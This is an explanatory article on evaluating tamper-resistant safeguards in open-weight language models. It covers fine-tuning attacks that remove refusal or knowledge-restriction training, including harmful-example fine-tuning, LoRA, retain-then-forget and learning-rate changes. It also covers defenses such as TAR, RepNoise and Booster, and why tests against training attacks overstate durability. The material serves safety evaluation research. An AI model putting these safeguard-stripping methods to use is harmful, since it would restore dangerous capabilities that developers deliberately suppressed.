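# Held-out fine-tuning attack suites for testing tamper-resistant safeguards

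## Safeguards for open-weight models and the fine-tuning attacks that test them

A held-out fine-tuning attack suite is a set of retraining procedures that evaluators run on a language model to test whether its safety properties survive attacks its developers did not prepare for. These suites test open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and change. A safeguard is a property that developers train into the weights to limit misuse, and its tamper resistance, or durability, is how well it survives changes to the weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on much less text. Businesses and researchers fine-tune models to adapt them to their own work, while a fine-tuning attack uses the same procedure to remove a safeguard.

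### Why the protection has to sit in the weights

A company that serves a model from its own computers can still monitor traffic for misuse, close accounts, filter requests and replies, and withdraw the model after launch. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that is downloaded over three million times a month and whose copies nobody can recall.

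Filters and licences are no more effective. Whoever runs the model also controls the software around it, so they can remove a filter. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) points out that users can remove the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting a few lines of code. A developer can enforce a licence only against people it can identify and sue. Vetting applicants stops working once one copy leaks, as happened with Meta's Llama.

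The remaining safeguards in an open-weight model are those the developer trained into its weights. For most chat models, this means refusal training, in which the model is trained further on example conversations and human ratings until it declines harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo this. Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo were fine-tuned on 10 to 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, compared with the thousands or millions of examples used in the original safety training. Both models then complied with harmful requests that were not in the fine-tuning data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough, at a cost of under $0.20. Another set of ten examples, which contained nothing toxic but taught the model to put obedience first, also worked. Fine-tuning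 on ordinary instruction data weakened refusals too, though less.

Research on how safety training changes a model suggests why the attack takes so little effort. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's capabilities and leaves them in place, so removing the wrapper restores the old behaviour. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) links several attacks to the fact that standard safety training mainly affects the first few tokens, or word pieces, of a response. If the protection lies mainly in those tokens, an attacker only needs to change how the answer begins. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) builds on this finding and tries to extend the effect of training further into the response.

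### Refusing and not knowing

A refusal safeguard trains a model not to give dangerous answers, even though it still can. A knowledge-restriction safeguard aims to leave the model without the knowledge to give them. Developers of knowledge-restriction safeguards use a forget set of text whose content the defense should suppress and a retain set on which the model should stay unchanged.

Fine-tuning on a handful of examples of compliance may be enough to defeat a refusal safeguard, since the model already has the capability. If the model is truly ignorant, the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, which takes more data and more training. Many knowledge-restriction methods do not make the model truly ignorant, however. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge the model has already acquired, and Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for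 Open-Weight LLMs* that these methods often leave the information in a form that is easy to recover.

Filtering out hazardous text before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, protects better against fine-tuning attacks. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works when developers remove an entire scientific domain but has little effect on general tendencies such as toxicity or refusal. A model trained without text on biological threats can also still answer questions about them when someone pastes the relevant paper into the prompt, a weakness that fine-tuning tests won't detect.

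### The parts of a fine-tuning run

Every fine-tuning attack repeats one short loop. The program draws a few examples from a dataset, measures how badly the model predicts them, works out which small change to the weights would improve the prediction, and makes that change. For a chat model, Qi and colleagues write the goal of the whole run as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta\right)$$

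Here θ is the released weights and Δθ is the attacker's change to them. Each of the m examples has a system prompt s (standing instructions to the model), a user message u and a target reply a. Fine-tuning makes the target replies more probable. An attack on a knowledge-restriction safeguard usually applies the same loss to running text, such as papers from the suppressed field.

Nine choices fix a run.

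| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Supplies the text that the run teaches the model to reproduce |
| Loss | Scores how far the model's predictions are from that text; training pushes the score down |
| Optimizer | Converts the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, into an actual change of the weights |
| Learning rate and schedule | Set the size of each change, and how that size rises or falls over the run |
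| Batch size | Sets how many examples go into each change; larger batches give a steadier direction |
| Number of steps | Sets how many times the weights change |
| Update type | Decides which weights may move: all of them in full-parameter fine-tuning, or only a small added correction in low-rank adaptation (LoRA) |
| Prompt format | Marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins |
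| Seed | Fixes the random choices, such as the order in which examples arrive |

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines an attack in much the same way, by its trainable parameters, optimizer, step-size rule and random sampling. It measures resistance as a hitting time, which is the number of updates before the loss on the attack data reaches a set level. If the loss never reaches that level, the hitting time is counted as infinite.

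The settings of a fine-tuning attack interact, so a single number rarely describes how strong the attack is. For example, 500 steps process 32,000 examples at a batch size of 64 but only 4,000 at a batch size of 8. A claim that a defense "resists 500 steps" could therefore refer to very different amounts of training.

### What evaluators measure after the attack

Nearly all of this work measures both how much of the potential for misuse an attack restores and how capable the model still is.

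Researchers usually measure knowledge restriction with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Guessing scores 25%. The questions test expert knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge, on the reasoning that a model without this related knowledge will also lack the hazardous knowledge. However, Qi and colleagues saw cases in which WMDP accuracy did not reflect whether a model had lost a category of weapons knowledge.

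A WMDP score after an attack means little without a control score from the same model without the defense, ideally after the same attack but at least with no attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) report in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that an unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 70.5% on the biosecurity questions and 47.8% on the chemical ones. They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activations on hazardous text toward a random vector. After their attacks, the RMU model averaged 46.0% in chemistry. That is close to complete recovery, whereas 46% in biosecurity would have meant that about half of the suppressed accuracy was still missing.

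To test refusal safeguards, evaluators send the attacked model harmful requests and grade the replies. StrongREJECT, a widely used grader, scores each reply from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was, so a reply that agrees to help but then rambles scores low.

Evaluators mostly measure general capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, or its harder successor MMLU-Pro. They need to measure it before the attack because a developer could achieve perfect tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, and again afterwards because an attack can wreck the model while removing the safeguard. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore count only attacks that lower the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. When they dropped that limit, they obtained models that scored as harmful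 on StrongREJECT but might have been too damaged to help anyone do harm.

Tamirisa and colleagues, by contrast, consider damage to the attacked model acceptable. Where their safeguard held, the model also did badly on benign questions, but they see keeping it useful as the attacker's problem. That is reasonable for a developer worried only about misuse. However, the paper acknowledges that the safeguard could also damage the model of an ordinary user whose fine-tuning data happens to include some text from the forget set.

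### From self-destructing models to the defenses of 2026

The idea of training a model to resist retraining goes back to Henderson and colleagues, who called the goal "task blocking". They wanted a harmful use to require so much data or computation that an adversary would rather start from scratch, while permitted uses still required little. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), simulated the adversary's fine-tuning during training. In a small experiment, MLAC largely stopped a BERT-style model, an early type of language model that does not generate text, from learning to identify people's gender, without hurting its ability to classify their professions. Simpler adversarial training, without the simulated fine-tuning, did little to increase the data or computation an adversary needed.

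Two methods brought the idea to modern chat models in 2024. *Representation Noising* (RepNoise) pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text toward random directions, leaving little for an attacker to rebuild from. Tamirisa and colleagues' method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. On biosecurity questions, the TAR model rose from 28.1% before the attacks to an average of 35.2% after them, while the RMU model rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. However, TAR reduced general knowledge, lowering accuracy on the retained MMLU subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. It also did much less to preserve refusals. After the attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary refusal-trained model.

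By the end of that year, Qi and colleagues had re-examined both methods and found that small changes to the test, even reshuffling the training data, could make them fail.

Researchers still kept proposing new defenses. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, list fifteen, twelve of them dated 2025 or later, and sort them by what they try to prevent the attacker from achieving. Anchoring methods try to keep the model from learning the harmful behaviour. Self-destruction methods let the model learn it but make its general ability collapse in the process. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) follows the approach of MLAC and TAR with larger simulated attacks.

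A separate line of work moved the defense into pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added periodic training steps that push the model away from the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. At about one billion parameters, the *DETER* model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for a model protected by filtering alone. This twentyfold gain grew with model size, but the attack still required little data, since two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

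Safeguards that developers apply after pretraining did worse in broad tests in 2026. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defenses, and found at least one attack on each model that raised its StrongREJECT score above 0.74 within the capability limit.

### Training attacks and test attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues gave the field a useful notation. A_train is the set of simulated attacks that a developer uses while building the defense, and A_test is the set that evaluators run on the finished model. If G is the safeguard and θ_G the released weights, the worst-case result is

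$$\min_{\text{attack}\,\in\,A_{\text{test}}}\ \text{safety}\left(\text{attack}(\theta_G)\right)$$

where "safety" might be the error rate on WMDP. The 35.2% quoted above is an average over attacks, and an average can look good while one attack succeeds completely. An adversary needs only that one.

A durability result therefore depends on which attacks A_test contains. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating household safes. A TL-15 label certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for fifteen minutes. A durability result is likewise limited to the tools and time tested, but someone who holds the weights can use other tools and take longer.

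When A_test repeats A_train, a good score shows that the defense withstands those particular attacks, and it may also withstand others. TAR's simulated attacks on biosecurity lasted 64 steps, and many of its 500-step test attacks also failed, which is evidence that the protection transfers to longer attacks. However, several developers describe their own protection as local. *Representation Noising* is described as a defense against "in-distribution" attacks, whose data resemble the data used to build it. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which reshapes the model so that harmful training progresses slowly, warns that its protection may weaken when the harmful behaviour differs substantially from the proxy data used to build the defense.

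Casper and colleagues observe that papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial examples, while tests by other groups have confirmed resistance to only several hundred fine-tuning steps. The comparison is rough because one figure counts examples and the other counts steps. The same review notes that existing methods train against only a narrow class of attacks. It remains unclear how well a defense that withstands A_train will withstand a held-out attack, which differs from every attack in A_train in at least one stated dimension and played no part in the defense's development.

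## Why a defense looks stronger against the attacks it was trained on

Training a model against simulated attacks selects weights that resist those attacks, and some of that resistance may not carry over to other attacks. TAR, the defense by Tamirisa and colleagues, is a clear example because its training objective explicitly includes A_train, the set of simulated attacks.

### How TAR trains against a simulated attack

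TAR first applies an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this is Random Mapping, which assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model to align its internal activations on forget-set text with those vectors. Random Mapping alone lowers accuracy on the biosecurity questions to 27.3%, close to guessing, but fine-tuning attacks then raise it to 61.6% on average. TAR's second stage is meant to make the safeguard withstand such attacks.

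For the knowledge-restriction models, the second stage runs for 750 rounds. In each round, the training program does the following:

1. It starts from the current weights and fine-tunes them for 64 steps with an attack sampled from A_train.
2. At points along that run, for example every fourth step, it computes a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked weights. The loss is low if the safeguard is still working at that point.
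3. It returns to the weights from before the attack and computes a retain loss, which is low if the model still performs normally on harmless text.
4. It combines the gradients of the two losses and updates the original weights. The attacked weights are of no further use.

Treating each point along the run as the end of a shorter attack saves a lot of computation, because one 64-step run simulates attacks of many lengths. These attacks share the same opening steps, so they are not independent. The developers give 80% of the forget set to the simulated attacker and compute the tamper-resistance loss on the other 20%, which keeps the attacker's text separate from the text used for scoring.

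The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim A_{\text{train}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta);\,D_{\text{TR}}\big)\Big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\big(\theta;\,D_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

where D_TR is the reserved forget-set text and D_retain is the retain set. The retain loss has two parts. One is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and the other is the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had at the start of the second stage. The two λ values set the balance between resistance and usefulness. When the developers raised λ_TR from 1 to 4 and left λ_retain at 1, average biosecurity accuracy after the attacks fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, but accuracy on the retained general-knowledge subjects also fell, from 62.5% to 54.7%.

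Step 4 is difficult because the attacked weights depend on the original weights through dozens of optimizer steps, and differentiating through all of them would take a great deal of computation in a model with billions of parameters. TAR therefore writes the attacked weights as the original weights plus a change, and treats the change as a constant. It can then apply the gradient computed at the attacked weights directly to the original weights. In effect, each update moves the original weights in the direction that would have made the attacked model safer, assuming the attacker would still make the same change.

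For biosecurity, A_train contains six attacks, which combine three arrangements of the training text with two learning rates. All six use full-parameter fine-tuning with the same optimizer and batch size.

### Why entropy replaced cross-entropy

The obvious tamper-resistance loss is the attacker's loss with its sign reversed. Henderson and colleagues used it in MLAC, the earlier defense on which TAR builds. A fine-tuning attacker minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Reversing the sign means the defender's loss is lower when that probability is lower after the attack.

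Tamirisa and colleagues tried maximizing the attacker's cross-entropy loss up to a cap and found that this protected the model only at the start of an attack. The attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few simulated steps but stayed low at later steps, so an attacker who continued a little longer would have recovered the protected knowledge. Without a cap, maximizing cross-entropy can make training diverge.

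Their replacement is the entropy of the model's predictions after the attack,

$$H(p)=-\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

where p(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so at that maximum every token has probability 1/128,256 and the attacker's cross-entropy is log 128,256, or about 11.76, whatever the correct token is. High cross-entropy alone is a weaker condition, since a model can be confidently wrong and still have a high loss.

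With entropy as the target, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps. The developers say they aimed to flatten the attacker's loss at a high value, whereas the cross-entropy version had only raised the loss at the start of the attack. This observation comes from training curves and does not prove that the loss would stay flat under another kind of attack.

Refusal safeguards need a different loss because the model should still give a coherent refusal after the attack. For these safeguards, TAR uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, so that the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

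### Four loss templates and the attacker in each

Zloczower and colleagues reduce fifteen defenses, including TAR, to four loss templates according to how each represents the future attacker. All four build on a standard alignment loss, L_align, which is the sum of a safety term for refusing harmful prompts and a capability term, L_c, for answering ordinary ones.

The first template protects the model against bounded disturbances:

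$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)+\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)$$

The defender looks for the most damaging disturbance δ within a permitted set Δ and trains the model to stay safe under it. Vaccine applies the disturbance to the model's internal activations, and VAA applies it to the weights. The simulated attacker always stays within Δ, but a real attacker can keep fine-tuning until the weights are well outside it.

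RepNoise belongs to the second template, which tries to remove harmful information:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\alpha\,R_{\text{purge}}(\theta;D_h)-\beta\,\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$$

L_h is the model's loss on harmful answers, which training increases because the term has a minus sign. R_purge penalizes any useful structure in the model's activations on the harmful text D_h. The defense protects against an attacker who relies on the internal features the model has when the defender trains it, but further training can change those features.

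TAR and MLAC use the third template, which simulates the attack itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\,R(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\text{SimAttack}(\theta;D_h)$$

R penalizes whatever the defender does not want in the attacked weights θ′. Booster simulates a single harmful step and penalizes the resulting drop in harmful loss. CTRAP also simulates one step, but trains the model to become useless on ordinary dialogue after that step. Both methods train only against the simulated attack, with its particular data and number of steps.

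The last template contains no simulated attack and ties harmful progress to a loss of general ability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta;D_h,D_c)$$

Here D_c is ordinary text. SEAM trains the gradients on harmful and ordinary data to point in opposite directions, so that a step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that undoing this will also damage its ability to follow instructions. Both assume that the attacker's training won't break the link between learning to give harmful answers and losing general ability.

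The boundaries between templates are not sharp. AntiDote, which trains against generated LoRA updates, appears under the first template in the paper's table and under the third in its text. All the templates share a weakness. The defender must choose a training loss before release, while the attacker has the weights and chooses a procedure afterwards, and nothing maintains the protection once fine-tuning starts to change the weights. Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defenses, none of them from the second template, and in all 72 of their long fine-tuning runs the defended model was more harmful at the end than at the start.

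### The result on training attacks as in-sample error

Statisticians do not judge a regression by how well it fits the data that produced it, because the fitting procedure chose the coefficients to suit those data. The same reasoning applies to a defense, with attacks in place of data points. Let ℓ(a, θ) be the harm that attack a recovers from weights θ, such as WMDP accuracy after the attack. A developer who trains against A_train is trying to lower

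$$R_{\text{train}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[\ell(a,\theta)\big]$$

while an evaluator with n test attacks can report either the average or the maximum:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a\in A_{\text{test}}}\ell(a,\theta),\qquad R_{\max}(\theta)=\max_{a\in A_{\text{test}}}\ell(a,\theta)$$

Take the case most favourable to the defender, in which the developer draws the training attacks at random from some population of attacks and the evaluator draws the test attacks from the same population. Let R_pop be the expected harm over that population, and let θ̂ be the weights that minimize R_train. Averaged over the developer's possible draws,

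$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{train}}(\hat\theta)\big]\ \le\ \min_{\theta}R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{pop}}(\hat\theta)\big]$$

The first inequality holds because θ̂ is the best choice for the attacks the developer drew, so on those attacks it does at least as well as the weights that are best for the whole population. The second holds because no weights can beat the population minimum. Adding a retain loss changes the middle term but not the order of the outer two terms, since for given weights the retain loss is the same whichever attacks the developer drew. The score on the training attacks is therefore optimistic on average, even when new attacks come from the same population. The gap could be small if A_train were large and varied.

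In practice, conditions are worse for the defender. Developers pick their training attacks by hand, and the six in TAR differ only in text and learning rate. Attackers look for the one attack that works best instead of sampling from a population, so the relevant figure is R_max, which is never lower than R_avg.

A defense can look stronger when its evaluation reports the average accuracy after attack instead of the maximum. Qi and colleagues examined the first version of TAR's evaluation, which reported an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of these used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defense. Suppose 26 attacks in a suite like this leave accuracy at 30% and the other two restore it to 65%. The average is then 32.5%, which makes the defense look successful, even though an attacker who uses either of those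 two recovers nearly all the knowledge.

### What happens when an attack joins the training set

Tamirisa and colleagues measured this gap directly, although they present the result for another purpose. Earlier versions of TAR had been broken by an attack they call retain-then-forget, which splits fine-tuning into a phase on harmless text and a phase on text from the forget set. They then added a 64-step version of the attack to A_train and compared the biosecurity results of the defenses trained with and without it.

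| Accuracy on biosecurity questions after attack | Attack absent from A_train | Attack included in A_train |
|---|---|---|
| Under retain-then-forget | 58.7% | 29.7% |
| Average over all 26 test attacks | 44.9% | 35.2% |

The attack recovered about three quarters of the undefended model's above-chance accuracy (70.5% before subtracting chance) when the defense had not trained on that attack, and about a tenth when it had. The model, the defense method and the test attacks were the same in both cases, so the change in A_train probably explains most of the 29-point difference.

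The developers see this result as good news because it shows they can patch a known weakness. Training on one more kind of attack also made the defense better against others. Retain-then-forget accounts for two of the 26 test attacks, and the mean over the other 24 still falls from about 43.8% to 35.7%. This is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that a defense only learns to resist the particular attacks it was trained on.

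However, the patch also changes what the test can measure. The 58.7% before the patch was a result on an attack outside the training set, while the 29.7% after it is an in-sample result, except that the test attack was longer, at 500 steps. It is unclear how closely the training and test versions of the attack match, because the paper's appendices give the two phases in different orders. Whatever the order, an evaluator who saw only the second defense and its 29.7% result could not tell how it would do against a similar attack that nobody had yet thought of.

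### Tuning a defense against a weak attack

Developers can also fit a defense to an attack without simulating that attack during training, by trying many settings of the defense, running the same attack on each resulting model and keeping the best one. Hossain and colleagues tuned defenses this way in *TAMPERBENCH*. They used a weak attack for the tuning because several defenses were designed for weaker threats than those in the full attack suite. The attack ran for at most 64 training steps, and 2% of its data was harmful.

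The team tested Booster and a variant of TAR on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. For each model, they first ran 40 trials on the undefended version to find the strongest form of the weak attack. With that form fixed, they searched for the defense settings that left the model least harmful after the attack. Then they searched again for the best form of the weak attack, this time against the tuned defense, and did the same for a full-strength LoRA attack.

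Tuning sometimes helped a great deal against the weak attack. Before tuning, Booster had a StrongREJECT score of 0.56 on both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. Tuning cut the Qwen3-8B score to 0.07, but the Llama-3-8B score only to 0.41. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it lowered the TAR variant's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also reduced the defenses' damage to general capability in five of the six cases. Under the full-strength attack, every defense scored 0.82 or higher on every model, with or without tuning.

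The same tuned Booster model scored 0.07 in one test and at least 0.82 in the other. If its developers had published only the first score, Booster would have looked like a near-complete defense.

The experiment isolates in-sample error less cleanly than the retain-then-forget comparison, because the full-strength attack was stronger as well as different, and a stronger attack should do more damage to any defense. The team also repeated its search for the best weak attack after tuning, so the 0.07 partly reflects some resistance to weak attacks with other settings. The result for the TAR variant is weak evidence about TAR itself, since the variant simulates one plain gradient step, while the original simulates 64 steps with a more capable optimizer. The experiment does show that a defense can improve greatly against the attack used for tuning and still give almost no protection against an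 attack that a holder of the weights could run just as easily.

### The precedent of adversarial examples

Research on image classifiers went through the same problem several years earlier. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The main defense, adversarial training, attacks the classifier during training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly:

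$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here the classifier f, with weights θ, must give image x_i its correct label y_i even under the worst alteration δ in the permitted set Δ. The first of the four templates above has the same form, except that the disturbance is inside the model instead of in the image.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so developers approximate it with a particular attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel in a single step, takes the least computation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and finds more damaging alterations. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and then attacked them with PGD. One classifier trained on plain FGSM labelled 85% of unaltered images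 correctly and 0% of the images altered by PGD, even though training and testing used the same limit on the size of the alteration and differed only in the method of finding it.

This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) observed it at about the thirteenth pass through the training data. Accuracy against FGSM, the attack used in training, suddenly rose on both the training and test images, while accuracy against PGD on the test images collapsed. The classifier had overfitted to the attack method rather than to the images, so testing FGSM on new images would have shown an improvement just as the defense failed. The corresponding mistake for fine-tuning attacks would be to test with held-out text but leave the rest of the attack unchanged.

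The same research shows that a training attack that takes little compute does not always produce a brittle defense. When Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random alteration instead of the unaltered image, accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 44%. A moderately larger step raised it to 46%, comparable to published results for classifiers trained on PGD. Doubling the original step size returned accuracy to 0%. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that later methods that add noise to the training attack reduce the problem further, but even a leading one fails when the permitted alterations are larger. A developer who tests only with the training attack cannot tell these successes from the failures.

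Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a suite of attacks to hold out of training. They trained image classifiers against an attack that can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, then tested them on six attacks of other kinds, including simulated fog, simulated snow and image warping. They scored each classifier by comparing its accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy they could reach by training on that attack, which they set to 100.

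| Permitted change per pixel during training | Score on the training attack | Average score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a limit of 4, the scores on the training attack and the unseen attacks both rose, so training on one attack helped against the others. Between 4 and 16, the score on the training attack rose by another 17 points, while the score on the unseen attacks fell by almost five. A developer who chose the limit by the score on the training attack would have picked 16 and got a classifier that was worse against the unseen attacks than one trained at 4. It would still have been much better than one with no adversarial training.

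Other defenses failed because they only made the standard attack malfunction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that damaging alterations still existed but the gradient was no longer useful for finding them. These defenses appeared to defeat attacks that follow the gradient step by step, but attacks designed to work around the obfuscation could get past them. TAR may have a similar weakness, since Qi and colleagues traced part of its effect to a spike in the gradients at the start of fine-tuning, which a gentler start avoids.

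The comparison with images has limits, because an adversarial example must stay close to the original image and adversarial training can at least try to cover that range. In 2020, classifiers trained on PGD still resisted attacks within the range, after many other defenses had been broken. A fine-tuning attacker has no such limit and only needs to end up with a working model. Open-weight models therefore face a larger set of attacks, and there is less reason to expect a few simulated attacks to represent it.

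### TAR's generalization from 64 steps to 500

The best evidence against this pessimism is that TAR, which was trained against simulated attacks of 64 steps, also resists most 500-step attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this held even when the attacks used biology text that was not in TAR's training data. In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's cross-entropy never fell below 7 and stopped falling after about 200 steps. The same attack on LLMU, an unlearning method without tamper-resistance training, succeeded in under 20 steps. A defense that had only memorized its simulated attacks should have failed sooner than TAR did.

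The design of TAR helps to explain this generalization. TAR computes its loss at many points along each simulated attack, so it trains against a range of attack lengths and pushes the model toward a region where the attacker's loss is flat. In that region, more steps of the same kind bring the attacker little progress. The developers also varied the length of the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps. Protection lasted well beyond the simulated length but still depended on it, with longer simulations producing a higher and longer plateau in the 1,000-step test.

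A defense that withstands longer attacks than it trained on may still fail when another part of the attack changes. The version of TAR that had not trained on retain-then-forget lost most of its protection under that attack, which was also 500 steps long. The finished version still gave uneven protection against LoRA and some learning rates outside its training range, which Tamirisa and colleagues attribute to the attacks they sampled during training. The evidence on length is also weaker beyond 500 steps. When they repeated a 1,000-step attack five times with the training examples in a different order, the plateau held for the first 500 steps in every run, but the results then began to diverge.

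## What makes an attack held out

A held-out attack may differ from the training attacks only in batch size, or it may use text, an optimizer and an update type that were all absent from the defense's training. Evaluators therefore need to state how much each test attack differs from the training attacks, and in which respects.

### Grades of separation

The smallest useful separation is to test on new examples from the same dataset. The developer splits a dataset before building the defense, simulates attacks with one part and saves the other for testing. A defense that fails this test has only learned to resist particular passages. Even if it passes, it may still depend on the dataset's style and vocabulary, which matters because real attackers seldom use the developer's own dataset.

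Fine-tuning on a new dataset about the same subject is closer to what an attacker would do. If the developer simulated attacks with biology textbooks, the evaluator might attack with research papers, which cover the same suppressed knowledge but differ in wording, length and difficulty.

The evaluator can also attack with a new subject or kind of data, such as harmless conversations or a different type of harm. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) made an early distinction between in-domain generalization, where the defender and attacker use different samples from the same domain, and cross-domain generalization, where they use different domains. For example, a defense built with toxic text might face an attack that uses harmful questions and answers. *Representation Noising* reports achieving only in-domain generalization.

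A new training configuration keeps the same text but changes the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size, update type, prompt format or order of the examples.

Finally, there are attacks the developers never saw. If someone outside the team designs an attack after the defense is finished, the developers cannot have adjusted the defense to it, even unintentionally. Such an attack can be ordinary. Qi and colleagues broke TAR most reliably with an attack that differed from one in TAR's own test suite only in its learning-rate schedule. Outsiders can also study a finished defense and target its weak point. Qi and colleagues call this an adaptive attack and consider such attacks necessary for any claim of robustness. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports a later outside test of TAR and SEAM.

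One attack can combine several of these separations, so they do not form a single ladder. A simple count helps to compare attacks. If a is an attack with settings a₁, a₂ and so on, its separation from the training set is the number of settings in which it differs from the closest training attack:

$$\text{sep}(a)=\min_{a'\in A_{\text{train}}}\ \#\{\,j : a_j\neq a'_j\,\}$$

A separation of zero means the evaluator is repeating a training attack. The count weights every change equally, so halving the batch size counts as much as switching from full-parameter fine-tuning to LoRA, even though switching to LoRA has weakened TAR far more.

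Most published suites stay at a separation of one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so deliberately in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. They tested four defenses, mainly on image generators and image classifiers, and varied the harmful data, the adaptation strategy or the model's initialization, one at a time. When protection fails in this design, the evaluator knows which change was responsible. In many of their cases, one change was enough for the defended model to relearn the harmful capability nearly as well as an undefended one. However, a defense that survives each change separately may still fail when an attacker makes two of them together.

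### An audit of TAR's biosecurity attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues list the settings of every attack they used to train and test TAR, so readers can check how much of the test was new. The six biosecurity training attacks all use AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, and update all of the model's parameters for 64 steps at a batch size of 64. Each uses one of two learning rates, without warmup (a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training). Two attacks use biology passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, two use a biology dataset from a project called Camel, and two are retain-then-forget attacks that also draw on the Pile passages.

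The February 2025 version of the paper tests the biosecurity model with 26 attacks, each 500 steps long, a length that no training attack used. The table compares each test attack with the closest training attack in the same subject and counts the differences other than length.

| Difference from the closest training attack, apart from length | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
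| None | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Retain-set text alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Different arrangement of the retain and forget phases | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dataset absent from defensive training | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimizer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lower learning rate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Warmup | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Lower learning rate and warmup | 1 | 0 | 1 |
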